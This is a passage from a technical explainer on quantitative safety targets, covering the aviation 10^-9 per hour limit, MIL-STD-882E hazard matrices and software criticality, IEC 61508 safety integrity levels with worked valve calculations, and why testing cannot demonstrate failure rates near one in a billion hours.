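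10^-9 is even harder to reconcile with the older meaning of the term, a condition that nobody expects on any transport aircraft. Koopman's message includes another participant's estimate that 10^-9 amounts to one catastrophic accident every 6 to 10 years. The figures behind that estimate imply a fleet of about 25,000 aircraft, each flying 10 to 15 hours a day, which is far larger than the fleet of any one type. The estimate also covers only one failure condition. If every aircraft in that fleet had 100 conditions at the limit, there would be roughly 9 to 14 catastrophes a year.

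Koopman calls 10^-9 a legacy number that could easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is that no aircraft of a type ever suffers such a failure. The table supports that range. For a thousand aircraft, a limit of 10^-10 would still leave one expected catastrophe, and a limit of 10^-11 would leave 0.1. But Koopman also gives a reason not to keep tightening the limit. At some point the anticipated failures become so rare that most of the remaining risk comes from failure conditions the designers did not anticipate, which a stricter limit does not reduce.

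### Why the FAA has kept the number

The FAA does not regard its limits as accident-rate goals, so it does not treat ten expected catastrophes as a forecast or an acceptable result. It intends the numbers only for evaluating "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, alongside fail-safe design and engineering judgement. It has kept the values used for Concorde because, it says, service experience shows that this combination still achieves acceptable safety.

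This is a reasonable answer to the fleet-size calculation, which assumes that every condition is exactly at its limit, but it changes the purpose of the 10^-9 figure. In the British derivation, 10^-7 was an allowance for accidents, and 10^-9 was a hundredth of that allowance. EASA still includes this reasoning in its guidance and calls it "reasonable to expect" that serious accidents from all such failure conditions will be no more frequent than one per ten million flight hours. The FAA recounts the same history but keeps 10^-9 as a standard for comparing designs, so the limits for individual conditions do not need to add up to any particular accident rate.

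Service experience also supports the method as a whole more than it supports 10^-9. Manufacturers have applied the limit together with the ban on single failures, so we can't tell from a good record how much the limit contributed. A limit of 10^-8 with the same ban might have produced a similar record. Checking whether aircraft systems stay within 10^-7 per hour requires fleet data, and Vincent points out that no systematic process checks the assumptions in a safety assessment over the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Regulators may reopen an assessment after an accident or incident, but Vincent argues that they should continuously test its assumptions against the operational data that newer aircraft can supply at low cost.

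## How do the military probability levels of MIL-STD-882 work?

The US military grades hazards by severity and probability, as civil aviation does. In civil certification, the probability band is a limit that the design must meet, whereas under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), it helps determine how senior an official must be to accept the risk. Under the standard, no combination of severity and probability automatically rules a design out. The Department defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation.

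MIL-STD-882 applies to all military systems, including their software, from design to disposal. The current version is revision E, which the Department of Defense amended with Change 1 in September 2023.

### Six levels, with optional numbers

Engineers begin with a hazard, a condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. They assign the mishap to one of six probability levels. The verbal definitions of the levels are mandatory unless a military department has formally approved alternatives. The numbers for the levels come from Appendix A, which is only guidance.

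| Level | In the life of one item | Across the fleet | Optional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced | 10^-1 or more |
| B, Probable | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 10^-2 up to 10^-1 |
| C, Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 10^-3 up to 10^-2 |
| D, Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected | 10^-6 up to 10^-3 |
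| E, Improbable | So unlikely that it may be assumed not to occur | Unlikely, but possible | Below 10^-6 |
| F, Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None given |

Probable and Occasional each span a factor of ten, but Remote spans a factor of 1,000. A mishap with a probability of 9 × 10^-4 is 900 times as likely as one at 10^-6, but both are Remote. Level F is for hazards that designers have removed altogether. Warnings, training and protective equipment cannot move a hazard into it.

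The mandatory text gives only one probability threshold, stating that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. In a 2012 conference briefing on *MIL-STD-882E*, Robert Smith of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton explains that a study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense had concluded that compulsory numerical analysis would be problematic and could create a false sense of certainty. The Department still prefers representative data where they exist, and programs must record any numerical definitions they use.

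### Severity, the matrix and the signature

There are four severity categories. A mishap belongs to the worst category for which it meets any one of the criteria.

| Category | Harm to people | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million up to $10 million |
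| 3, Marginal | At least one lost work day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 up to $1 million |
| 4, Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Below $100,000 |

"Catastrophic" is broader in MIL-STD-882 than in the airliner rules, where it means multiple deaths. The military category includes a single death, or the crash of a $10 million drone that hurts nobody.

The severity category and the probability level together form a code, such as 1D for a Catastrophic mishap at the Remote level. A matrix assigns each code one of four risk levels. The table below shows which probability levels lead to each risk level in each severity category.

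| Severity | High risk | Serious risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | A, B or C | D | E | Never |
| 2, Critical | A or B | C | D or E | Never |
| 3, Marginal | Never | A or B | C, D or E | Never |
| 4, Negligible | Never | Never | A or B | C, D or E |

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defense systems, specifies who must accept each level of risk. The program manager accepts Low and Medium risks. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepts Serious risks, and the acquisition executive of the military department or of the whole Department of Defense accepts High risks. A representative of the system's future users must also formally agree to Serious and High risks. The Air Force renamed its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" on July 4, 2026, according to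 AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), so officials with that title presumably now accept Serious risks there.

An official must accept the risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. A system may need several acceptances, such as one before a flight test and another before it enters service. If later mishaps show that a risk is higher than engineers had thought, an official must accept the revised risk.

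Even when an official can sign to accept a risk, the Department of Defense tells programs to eliminate the hazard if possible and otherwise to reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. Programs should first consider changes to the design, then protective devices, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, they should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone.

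Military organizations can adapt the scheme. Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test center, uses only three risk levels, according to its local rules in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). The center's commander can accept High risks without consulting anyone outside it.

### From a fault tree to a signature

Smith uses the inadvertent firing of a gun to show how to assign a level numerically. A fault tree combines the estimated probabilities of the contributing failures and gives a probability of 1.08 × 10^-4 for the inadvertent firing. This is between 10^-6 and 10^-3, so the level is Remote.

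If a stray shot could kill someone, the hazard is Catastrophic, its code is 1D and the risk is Serious. The risk would fall to Medium only if the probability dropped below 10^-6, which is more than a hundred times lower. A design change that made the gun fifty times less likely to fire would therefore not change the risk level. The probability could also rise ninefold before the hazard became Occasional and the risk High.

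Another of Smith's examples falls close to 10^-6, the boundary between Remote and Improbable. In 500,000 simulation runs, a failure occurred 125 times, a probability of 2.5 × 10^-4. A separate set of 577 trials produced no failures, which supports an upper limit of about 5.2 × 10^-3 at 95 percent confidence. Smith multiplies the two figures to get 1.3 × 10^-6, which is Remote. About 750 trials without a failure would have brought the product down to the boundary without any change to the design, so the level depends partly on how much testing is done.

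Smith uses service data and the verbal definitions to rate the rollover of armored trucks. The military had 20,000 of these trucks in the field and recorded 751 rollovers in nearly five years, 21 of which killed a total of 32 Americans. Smith rates the hazard Occasional because it "will occur several times" across the fleet. By the optional numbers, rollovers of any kind would be Probable, at nearly 4 per 100 trucks, while fatal ones would be just inside the Occasional band, at about 1 per 1,000. To rate the risk of death, engineers need the rate of fatal rollovers, because the probability has to refer to the same outcome as the severity. Here both rates give the same result, since a Catastrophic hazard is a High risk at either level.

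### The same word in different units

Under the Arnold center's rules, a hazard probability is "without meaning" unless it refers to a specific exposure period, which is up to 30 years for most equipment. But Appendix A lets engineers choose whether to count mishaps per item lifetime, flight hour, missile firing, mile or year.

Suppose a program measures probability over each item's lifetime, and each item operates for 10,000 hours. The upper limit of Improbable, 10^-6 per lifetime, is then equivalent to 10^-10 per hour, which is ten times stricter than the civil limit for an "extremely improbable" failure condition.

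The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) uses the same six names but gives probabilities per flight hour or per sortie. Improbable means below 10^-6 per flight hour, which is 10,000 times higher than a limit of 10^-10. Remote covers only 10^-6 to 10^-5, Occasional goes up to 10^-4, and Probable goes up to 10^-3. At 1.08 × 10^-4 per flight hour, an inadvertent gun firing would be Probable instead of Remote, and the risk would be High.

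The Air Force's numbers fit the verbal definitions better than those in Appendix A. Over a life of 10,000 hours, a Probable mishap would happen one to ten times, which agrees with "several times in the life of an item". In Appendix A, Probable means a probability below 0.1, so if the exposure is an item's whole life, fewer than one item in ten would ever have the mishap. The appendix's words and numbers agree only if a lifetime contains about a hundred units of exposure, such as a hundred missions.

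The choice between measuring probability per use and per flight hour is hardest for equipment used only in an emergency. Suppose an ejection seat fails once in 500 uses, and crews eject once in 100,000 flight hours. The probability of a fatal seat failure is 2 × 10^-3 per use, which is Frequent, but only 2 × 10^-8 per flight hour, which is Improbable. The Air Force requires engineers to calculate both and use whichever gives the greater risk, so this seat is a High risk. Without that rule, an unreliable seat could get a good rating because crews seldom need it.

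### Can the matrix rank risks?

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that risk matrices give identical ratings to very different risks and sometimes rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When the more severe hazards are also rarer, as is common, a matrix can rank them less accurately than chance would.

The military matrix can produce such a reversal. Here are two hazards that threaten only financial loss:

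| | Hazard X | Hazard Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10^-6 (Remote) | 9 × 10^-4 (Remote) |
| Loss if it happens | $10 million (Catastrophic) | $9 million (Critical) |
| Expected loss | $10 | $8,100 |
| Risk level | Serious | Medium |
| Who accepts it | Program executive officer | Program manager |

Y has an expected loss 810 times greater than X, but it gets the lower rating and the more junior signature.

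The matrix is also coarse within a single code. A Critical hazard at the Remote level can have an expected loss of anything from $1 to nearly $10,000. The Catastrophic category has no upper limit, so one death counts the same as the loss of a ship with its whole crew. Improbable has no lower limit, so a Catastrophic hazard is a Medium risk whether its probability is 10^-7 or 10^-12. As with the civil limit, the result depends on how finely engineers divide the hazards. A Catastrophic hazard with a probability of 5 × 10^-3 drops from High to Serious if they list ten equally likely causes as separate hazards.

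The usual defense of the matrix is that it assigns decisions to officials and does not measure risk. A rating only has to be roughly right to send a hazard to the right official. Expected loss also isn't the only reasonable basis for assigning decisions, because an organization may want senior officials to consider any hazard that could kill, however unlikely. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex acknowledges that its matrix does not scale severity and probability in proportion, and describes this as an expression of "hazard aversion".

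This defense justifies giving extra weight to severe outcomes in a matrix, but not the ratings of X and Y. Their losses differ by only a tenth, so aversion to severe outcomes cannot outweigh a 900-fold difference in probability. The ratings are reversed because the Remote band is so wide. The Air Force's narrower band reduces the largest possible reversal between a Remote Catastrophic hazard and a Remote Critical one from nearly a thousandfold to nearly tenfold.

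The matrix is therefore a reasonable way to decide who should look at a hazard, but a poor guide to which hazard to spend safety money on next. The U.S. Air Force also requires an estimate of "projected losses", the expected cost of the hazard over a stated future period. This estimate would show that Y matters more than X.

### Software: control and rigor instead of probability

The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, so engineers instead grade each function by the severity of the mishap it could contribute to and by how much control it has over hardware. The two grades give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum analysis and testing. The table shows the result when the possible mishap is Catastrophic.

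| Control category | What the software does | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | Same as above |
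| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent protections | 2 | Same, without analysis of code |
| 4, Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5, No safety impact | Controls nothing and reports nothing that matters to safety | 5 | None |

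Software requires less work when the worst mishap it could cause is less severe. Autonomous software has an index of 3 if that mishap would be Marginal and 4 if it would be Negligible. An index of 4 requires only safety-specific testing.

An index of 1 means that engineers must examine the software more thoroughly, not that the software is dangerous or the design unacceptable. If a program leaves out work that the index requires, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, and so on. The program manager then has to pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. A program therefore cannot treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. Once the work is complete, engineers use the results to judge how much the software adds to the risk of the whole system.

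The required tasks are only broad headings, so programs have to find the details elsewhere. The *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook Implementation Guide* (Smith, 2017) reports that programs new to software safety have difficulty extracting those details from the 344-page handbook that the Department of Defense recommends.

### From revision C to revision E, and the state of revision F

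The Department of Defense published the first edition of MIL-STD-882 in 1969 and revision C in 1993. In *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), the Department moved the detailed safety tasks out of the standard as part of a wider reform of military purchasing. Programs would specify what they required, and contractors would propose how to achieve it. System safety specialists resisted giving up revision C, according to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2005).

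The Department restored the tasks in revision E in 2012, after requests from government and industry. It kept the numerical values from revisions C and D but left only the verbal definitions in the mandatory section, as Karen Gill explains in a 2012 briefing on *MIL-STD-882E*. It also added the Eliminated level and the software assessment, raised the dollar thresholds for severity, and replaced a scale of risk values from 1 to 20 with codes such as 1D.

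It also dropped the term "residual mishap risk", the risk that remains after all mitigation. In another 2012 briefing on *MIL-STD-882E*, Lucy Rodriguez explains that this concept called for accepting risk at only one point, whereas a March 2007 policy required acceptance before any exposure to a known hazard. The concept also encouraged programs to treat hazards as "closed" and stop looking for ways to reduce the risk further.

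Change 1 left this system in place. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the main purpose of Change 1 was to bring civilian harm into safety reviews of future weapons, for example through features that let operators abort a weapon after launch. The other edits were minor.

A revision F depends on a joint working group that the Department chartered in 2021. The law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where practical, so the group first looked for one to replace MIL-STD-882. It considered only one of 31 candidates worth a full evaluation, the industry standard GEIA-STD-0010, and rejected it in December 2022. The faults Hales lists include that it has no mandatory risk matrix and doesn't require approval before exposing people to a hazard.

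The group's technical experts then identified 62 gaps in revision E. In an October 2024 briefing on *MIL-STD-882E*, Chris DeLuca and Wil Vega of the Pentagon's engineering office reported that the group could still recommend revising the standard, canceling it or replacing parts of it. If the Department keeps it, the Air Force will prepare revision F in increments, followed by a revision G. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's standards catalog still listed *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current edition.

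## How does IEC 61508 turn a tolerable risk into a safety integrity level?

IEC 61508 compares how often a dangerous event would happen without protection with how often people are prepared to tolerate it. A safety function has to reduce the first frequency to the second, and the size of that reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). An engineer using IEC 61508 works out a separate target for each protective function, whereas an aircraft designer has one fixed limit for each grade of severity.

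IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems that contain electrical, electronic or programmable parts, in any industry. A safety function is one specific action that such a system takes, for example closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel rises too high.

### Who decides what is tolerable?

Engineers first estimate how often the equipment and its ordinary controls would produce each dangerous event. If the estimate exceeds the tolerable frequency, they redesign the equipment or add protection. The standard calls the remaining difference between the two frequencies the "necessary risk reduction".

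IEC 61508 does not specify the tolerable frequency. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the general requirements, does not set a SIL for any function or prescribe a method of choosing one. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995), a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that the appropriate level of safety is a legal question outside the standard's scope. Draft guidance from the IEC (2025) tells users to consider the law, regulators' advice, industry standards and discussions with the parties involved. A company may limit the total yearly risk to its most exposed worker and allocate a percentage of that limit to each safety function, much as British regulators gave each catastrophic aircraft failure a hundredth of the total.

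The standard defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society". Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that this doesn't identify who accepts the risk. People kept driving in Germany when more than 5,000 people a year were dying on the roads. If that counts as acceptance, German roads are safe by the standard's definition, and so are the roads in every other country. The procedure works with any tolerable frequency, but the resulting SIL is only as defensible as that frequency.

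### Two scales for four levels

The standard has two scales. The low-demand scale covers functions that have to act no more than once a year and uses the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFDavg). The other scale covers functions that act more often or work continuously and uses the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

| Level | Low demand: PFDavg | Factor by which the function reduces risk | High or continuous demand: PFH |
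|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 up to 10^-1 | 10 to 100 | 10^-6 up to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 up to 10^-2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^-7 up to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 up to 10^-3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^-8 up to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 up to 10^-4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10^-9 up to 10^-8 |

Redmill (2000) explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that the two scales differ by a factor of 10^4 because a year is roughly 10^4 hours (8,760). If a function faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in a hundred, it fails to prevent an accident about once a century, or about 10^-6 times per hour. The upper limits of SIL 2 are 10^-2 failures per demand on one scale and 10^-6 failures per hour on the other. These limits allow the same accident rate only at one demand a year. At one demand every ten years, a low-demand function at the SIL 2 limit would allow a tenth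 as many accidents.

### A worked case: overpressure in a vessel

Suppose the pressure in a vessel would become dangerous once every ten years, a frequency of 10^-1 per year, and the tolerable frequency of a rupture is 10^-4 per year. Protection must reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. The vessel already has a mechanical relief device, which engineers assume will fail on one demand in ten. That leaves 10^-2 ruptures per year, so the new safety function may fail on at most

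10^-4 ÷ 10^-2 = 10^-2

of its demands. This is exactly the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A SIL 1 function could fail up to ten times too often, so the engineers specify SIL 2. If they gave the relief device no credit, the target would be 10^-3 and they would need SIL 3.

The new function uses a shutdown valve that stops the flow into the vessel. The valve normally stays open, so nobody will notice if it sticks until a test or a real emergency. If such dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate λ of 2 × 10^-6 per hour, and technicians test the valve every year, the probability that it has failed climbs from zero to about λT, or 1.75 × 10^-2, just before the test. The average is half of that:

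PFDavg = λT/2 = (2 × 10^-6 × 8,760)/2 ≈ 8.8 × 10^-3.

This is in the SIL 2 band. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* notes that the standard's calculation assumes equipment is "as good as new" after each test, so the true figure would be worse than the calculated one if a test missed some failures.

The valve alone accounts for most of the allowed PFDavg. A pressure sensor and a logic unit must also work, and if together they add 5 × 10^-7 dangerous undetected failures per hour, the total PFDavg rises to 1.1 × 10^-2, which is only SIL 1. Testing all three parts every six months would halve the total to 5.5 × 10^-3, which is in the SIL 2 range.

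The average also does not show how the risk changes between tests. The valve's probability of failure exceeds 10^-2 after about 5,000 hours and stays above it for the remaining 43 percent of the year. For long test intervals, the IEC draft suggests that users could require a function to be within its limit for a stated share of the time, such as 90 percent. To meet a 90 percent requirement, this valve would need a test about every seven and a half months.

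### The same valve with frequent demands

The valve fails dangerously only about once in 57 years. If it had to act 100 times a year, the next demand after a failure would come a few days later, cause an accident and reveal the fault, so there could not be more accidents than failures. Multiplying the number of demands by PFDavg would give 0.88 accidents a year, which is far too many. The failure rate is therefore the useful measure when demands are frequent. At 2 × 10^-6 per hour, the valve is in the SIL 1 band, although it reached SIL 2 with rare demands and yearly tests.

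The two scales are easy to confuse. Redmill's paper on the misuse of SILs considers equipment that fails dangerously 10^-2 times per hour, sets a tolerable rate of 10^-9 per hour, and concludes that the protection needs 10^-7 failures per hour, which it calls SIL 2. But dividing one hourly rate by another gives a probability per demand, and 10^-7 per demand is a hundred times below the lowest figure in the table. Since the equipment would need protection every 100 hours, the high-demand scale applies, and the protection would have to fail no more than about 10^-9 times per hour, which is the lower limit of the SIL 4 range.

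### Other ways to choose a SIL

The IEC guidance also describes two ways to determine a SIL without calculating it numerically. Engineers can use a risk graph, which leads to a SIL through a series of graded questions, or a matrix of severity and likelihood. Both methods put each factor in a range. Users can set the ranges so that a case with every factor at the worst end of its range still meets the target, but this makes most results stricter than necessary.

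Layer of protection analysis extends the overpressure calculation to more safeguards. In an example from the engineering company ABB, a loss of cooling water that could rupture a distillation column happens once in ten years. Four layers, each credited with a tenfold reduction, and a relief valve reduce the frequency to 10^-7 per year. A safety function with a failure probability of 10^-2 reduces it further to 10^-9 per year, or once in a billion years. This estimate is credible only if all those layers fail independently.

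### What a SIL requires besides the number

Claiming SIL 2 requires more than a calculated PFDavg of 8.8 × 10^-3. Lundteigen (2026), in the university course notes *Functional Safety*, lists further requirements: the hardware must tolerate enough faults, systematic failures must have a negligible effect, and the operator must keep using failures in service to check the function's reliability. When the function is unavailable, other measures must compensate.

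Fault tolerance is the number of faults a system can have and still do its job. Brazendale reports the minimum fault tolerances from the 1995 draft of the standard. They depend on how complex the parts are and how many faults the system's diagnostics can detect while it is running.

| Level | Faults to tolerate: simple parts with good failure data | Faults to tolerate: complex parts such as microprocessors |
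|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | None | None |
| SIL 2 | None | One, or none with medium diagnostics |
| SIL 3 | One, or none with high diagnostics | Two, or one with high diagnostics |
| SIL 4 | Two, or one with high diagnostics | Two, and high diagnostics are compulsory |

Under these rules, a single microprocessor could not provide a SIL 3 function, even if its calculated PFDavg were 5 × 10^-4. The rules have the same purpose as the FAA's ban on single failures, which applies only to catastrophic failures, but the draft requires more fault tolerance as the SIL rises.

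Redundancy can make false shutdowns more frequent. In the draft's examples of SIL 2 logic systems, one channel with good diagnostics needs a test every six months and shuts the plant down by mistake about once every 1.6 years. Two channels, either of which can trigger a shutdown, need a test only every 36 months but cause a false shutdown about once every 0.8 years. False alarms can themselves be dangerous. Redmill gives the example of a fire system that releases a smothering agent into a crowded room when there is no fire.

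Systematic failures need different protection, because the formula for PFDavg covers only random breakdowns. Brazendale describes a chemical plant where a gas valve opened by itself and released noxious gas. Someone had left out one ground connection when installing the control system, so the valve's circuit card responded to commands meant for another card. The error had been there for six years before a particular combination of plant conditions triggered it. Of 34 control-system incidents, HSE traced 15 mainly to the specification and seven to changes after commissioning. As Brazendale acknowledges, the sample is too small to generalize from, but a calculation based on component failure rates would have missed most of those causes.

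The standard therefore also grades each component's "systematic capability", the confidence that its protection against design errors is good enough for a given SIL. A manufacturer can demonstrate this by following the required development methods, which for software become stricter at each higher level, or by showing that the component is proven in use. The least capable component limits the SIL that engineers can claim for the whole function.

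The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a company that has met all the requirements to claim that the function achieves its target failure measure. A claim that a function containing complex software meets 10^-3 therefore rests partly on a convention about good practice, because no one has measured how much the software contributes to the probability of failure.

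### Where the bands came from

HSE published a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and guidelines for programmable safety systems in 1987. According to Brazendale, responses to the guidelines showed demand for a general standard, and the IEC's project followed. By 1995 the draft had the four SILs, but its scale for continuous demand was in dangerous failures per year, apparently with the same figures as the scale for failures per demand.

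Dividing those yearly figures by 10^4 hours per year gives the hourly figures in the published standard. This suggests that the 10^-9 per hour at the bottom of SIL 4 was converted from 10^-5 per year, not borrowed from aviation.

At the strict end of the scale, the IEC draft describes 10^-5 per demand and 10^-9 per hour as what relatively complex systems can achieve "at the present time". Brazendale attributes the limit to common-mode and systematic failures and warns of "the numbers game", in which engineers claim ever smaller probabilities on paper. For SIL 3 and 4, the 1995 draft did not accept a theoretical prediction alone, and required components with a long record in similar conditions.

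Under the 1995 draft, the makers of an ordinary control system could not claim fewer than one dangerous failure in ten years unless they had followed the standard. That rate is about 10^-5 per hour, the upper limit of SIL 1, which is the least demanding level.

Neither Brazendale nor the IEC derives the tenfold steps from accident data. Redmill reports that the standards' writers expected numerical values to become more useful if testing improved, and he describes the assignment of development methods to each SIL as a value judgement. The SIL bands seem to reflect what engineers thought could credibly be claimed for a safety system, whereas the aircraft limit came from an accident rate that regulators wanted to match. The tolerable risk enters separately, in the calculation for each plant.

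### Targets misread as measurements

Redmill's main criticism is that people read a SIL as a measured reliability when it is a target. For simple hardware with a known failure history, developers may be justified in claiming to have met the target. For software and complex electronics, testing cannot confirm in a practical time that a system meets the target, and following the prescribed process does not guarantee that it does. Redmill cites Hamilton and Rees, who describe the tempting but false argument that a system must be SIL 3 because its makers followed the SIL 3 process. Redmill also cites Lindsay and McDermid, who say the standards offer little guidance on assessing whether a system has achieved its SIL.

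A supplier may also misapply the label by advertising a "SIL 3 pump", since the danger of a pump failure depends on what the pump is for. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* reproduces the IEC's answer that a SIL is not a property of a system or component. "SIL 3" on a pump can only mean that the pump can support functions up to SIL 3, and using such a pump is not enough to achieve that level.

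Redmill also heard the claim that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", which leaves out the conditions for combining SILs. A British defense standard allowed such combinations under strict conditions, including independence. Redmill found no such allowance in IEC 61508, but Brazendale reports that the 1995 draft let designers "add" SILs if the systems differed in function, technology and maintenance and were physically separate.

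Redmill also sees a conflict with British law, which requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers set the SIL when they write the requirements, but they can't know what is practicable until they design the system. In the overpressure case, a valve tested yearly meets its share of the target, but the law may still require testing it twice a year if that costs little. Engineers can't tell this from the SIL.

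Despite these criticisms, Redmill doesn't propose abandoning SILs. "SIL 2" is convenient shorthand for a failure rate and a set of development methods, and the methods do increase confidence in the product. The IEC's reply addresses the misuse of labels on components but not the deeper objection, because the standard itself lets a company treat compliance as achieving the failure rate.

The misunderstandings persist. Intertek's *Using Risk, Context, and Justified Decisions to Define SIL* (2026) criticizes a recent article for assigning SILs directly to industries and types of application, a mistake that leads to over-engineered systems and unnecessary cost.

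### The third edition

The IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998 and the second in 2010. Voting on the main parts of the third edition closed on November 13, 2026, but a standards catalog still lists the IEC (2026) text as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until the third edition is published, the 2010 edition remains in force.

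The new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component has achieved, which addresses some of the confusion Redmill described. It sets more detailed requirements for the competence of staff and the independence of the people who check their work. The IEC (2026) hardware part adds requirements on diagnostics and common-cause failures, and the IEC (2026) software part adds requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The scope also clarifies how the standard applies to AI. The 2025 draft keeps the lower limits of 10^-5 per demand and 10^-9 per hour. The only changes to the IEC (2026) guidance on choosing a SIL update references and match it to the other parts.

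## Can testing show a failure rate of one in a billion?

No practical test can show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. The system would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take some 340,000 years on one test rig. Fault trees avoid this problem for hardware, but they leave out design mistakes, so engineers need either other evidence or a weaker claim for complex software.

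### How long a failure-free test must be

If a system fails at a constant rate r per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below r, engineers make the test long enough that a system with rate r would have only a 5 percent chance of passing:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) ÷ r ≈ 3/r.

For 99 percent confidence, the test must last 4.6/r hours. Test hours on identical units can be added together. NASA (2023) gives the example of 231 electronic parts that each run for 1,000 hours without failing. Those 231,000 hours support a failure rate below about 1.3 × 10^-5 per hour at 95 percent confidence.

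| Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one rig | Time on 100 rigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The 95 percent is the chance that a system whose rate was exactly r would have failed at least once during the test, not the probability that the system is good enough. The test also rejects many good systems. A system ten times better than required has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3/r hours, and a single failure lengthens the required test to about 4.7/r hours.

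*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out the rule's strict conditions for users of IEC 61508. Engineers must detect every failure, and the test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in future use. Suppose a company has logs of 10^8 failure-free hours for an operating system, about three times what SIL 3 requires. Those hours count only if the new application will give the operating system the same mix of inputs, and Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could demonstrate that.

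A single unfamiliar input can make software with a perfect record fail in a new application. For example, some programs have a maintenance mode, in which they stop performing their normal function, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. That combination may never occur in the logs but occasionally occur in the new application. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

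### Shortcuts that fall short

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so the expected time to see one failure when testing a single unit is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten units.

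They then asked whether engineers could do less testing by using a reliability growth model. Programmers fix each bug that a test reveals, and the model extrapolates from the falling failure rate. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.0008 after the sixth. But a flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10^-15 per input. According to the extrapolation, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

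Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the mean time to failure the system had reached by then, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The paper also cites a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing one such fault barely improves reliability, and the fix may introduce a worse one.

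Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. If each version fails at 10^-5 per hour and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together at roughly 10^-10 per hour. But engineers would have to verify that the failures are independent. If two versions fail together at 10^-7 per hour, a 100-year test has about an 8 percent chance of producing even one joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that the rate of joint failures is as hard to measure as the failure rate of a single ultra-reliable system.

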